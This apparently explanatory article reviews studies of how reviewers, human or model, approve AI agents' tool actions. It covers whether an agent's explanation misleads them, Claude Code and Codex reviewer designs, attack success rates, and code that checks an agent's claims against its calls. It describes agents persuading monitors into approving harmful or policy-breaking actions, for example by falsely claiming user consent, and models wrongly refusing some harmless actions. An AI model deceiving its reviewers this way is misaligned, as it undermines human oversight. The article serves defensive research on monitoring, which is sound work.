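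A mistaken refusal is also less disruptive when a model makes it, at least in Claude Code. The agent gets the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

### Does the agent's explanation mislead reviewers?

The card in the test normally includes the agent's explanation, and Kodathala and colleagues also measured what happens without it. They first used a simulated reviewer, a program that relies on the agent's words whenever the display includes any, and on the card's other fields otherwise. In their AgentDojo simulation, this reviewer let through 54% of harmful actions when the card included the explanation, the same share as with the agent's description alone. Without the explanation, it let through 5%.

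The first result follows almost entirely from how Kodathala and colleagues programmed the reviewer. The card can't help a reviewer that ignores it whenever the agent offers an explanation. The simulation shows how much harm a reviewer's habit of trusting the agent could do, but not how many reviewers have that habit. No people took part in any of these experiments, and the behaviour of every simulated reviewer was assumed. Kodathala and colleagues had also designed the card they were testing.

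When the explanation was removed, none of the 15 models changed more than two of its 34 decisions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On average, the models refused 98% of harmful actions with or without the explanation. They refused 16% of harmless actions with it and about 19% without it. That difference could be due to chance, or the explanation may have helped the models recognise a few legitimate requests.

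Anthropic nevertheless hides all of the agent's prose from the reviewer model in Claude Code. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's descriptions of those calls or the tools' output. Anthropic is concerned that an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

When Anthropic added Claude's messages and the tool output to what the reviewer saw, the reviewer did worse on the set of real actions that had gone beyond the user's instructions. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse, and it added both at once, so the tool output may have caused the decline. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

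These findings may be compatible with the 15-model test. In that test, a model could usually check the explanation against the card. For example, if the explanation said the email would go only to the manager but the card listed two recipients, the model could see that the explanation was false. A model can't use the card to disprove a claim like "the user approved this earlier", but few of the harmful actions in the test came with such a claim. Anthropic's reviewer makes most of its mistakes about consent, so a persuasive claim about permission could do more damage there. Kodathala and colleagues also cite a 2025 poster in which Za and colleagues found that agents' justifications made model monitors more likely to approve actions that broke a policy.

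OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex. Its reviewer model is a separate Codex agent. According to OpenAI, the reviewer typically sees the main agent's updates to the user, along with the user's messages, relevant tool calls and their output, and the exact request. OpenAI has the reviewer weigh the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely impact.

Comparing the two products can't show which choice is better. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test both, tried 72 attacks ten times each. No attempts succeeded against the three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's. But without a reviewer, the rates were already 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference comes from the agents, not from what their reviewers read. OpenAI has also updated its reviewer since the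 test.

### Where to put the agent's text

Removing the agent's text gives the agent no chance to argue for its own action. The simulated reviewer's result and Anthropic's unpublished comparison support removing it, but the 15-model test is evidence that doing so makes little difference. A model reviewer probably loses little as long as it can still see the user's request. People may miss the explanation more, though quoting the user's request next to the card would give them some of the reason for the action.

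Kodathala and colleagues recommend **collapsing and labelling** the agent's explanation. Their test supports the label, at least for models, which read the explanation in a box marked untrusted and still judged almost every action correctly. The test provides no evidence about collapsing, because the models received the full text and the simulated reviewer used the explanation as if the box were open. With people, a collapsed box could backfire. A reviewer who is happy with the card may never open the box, while one who notices an unfamiliar address may open it to find out whose address it is, and so read the agent's text just when they have become suspicious.

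**Showing the explanation after a first judgement** would let reviewers form an opinion before reading the agent's. The screen would show the card and ask for a provisional answer, then reveal the explanation and let the reviewer change that answer. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test this order. The closest support is Buçinca and colleagues' finding that making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice.

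A model reviewer could judge the action twice, once without the explanation and once with it, and pass the action to a person if the explanation turned a refusal into an approval. If other models behave like the 15 in the test, few actions would be passed on. Judging each action twice would also be cheap, since the whole test cost $8.48.

**Having code flag mismatches** would make the agent's text useful as something to check. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, require the agent to fill in a form with each tool call, stating the action's purpose, the tool, the data it will affect, any limits, the destination and the risk level. Fixed code compares these claims with the call itself and with the server's own record of what the user's request permits. The system refuses the call if a claim is contradicted, and sends it for review if a claim is uncertain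 or incomplete. Even a form with no errors can't authorise anything the ordinary permission rules would forbid.

For an amount of money, the claim has to satisfy

amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount permitted

For a set of data fields, such as the columns of a table, the rule is similar:

fields in the call ⊆ fields claimed ⊆ fields permitted

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The second rule, applied to recipients, would catch the blind-copy email whether or not the agent disclosed the extra address. If the agent listed only the manager, the call would contain a recipient missing from the claim. If it listed both addresses, the claim would contain a recipient the user hadn't permitted.

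The form therefore helps with omissions, because a list of recipients that leaves out an address is wrong, and code can detect the error. Zhu and Wang's software doesn't check free text, so the agent could fill in the form correctly and still write a misleading sentence beside it.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction, and the software allowed none of the 96. Because they wrote both the rules and the scenarios, this result shows that the software follows its specification, but not how often it would catch a real agent's errors. Existing controls had already withheld immediate approval from all 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, and the new check changed those results to refusals. Zhu and Wang didn't test whether human reviewers understand the results.

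The check also depends on the server having a correct record of what the user permits. That is feasible when the user has asked for a report to go to one named person, but much harder when the user has said "sort out this month's invoices", because someone or something must first decide which payments that covers. If a language model decides, it can misread the user's consent, as Anthropic's reviewer sometimes did.
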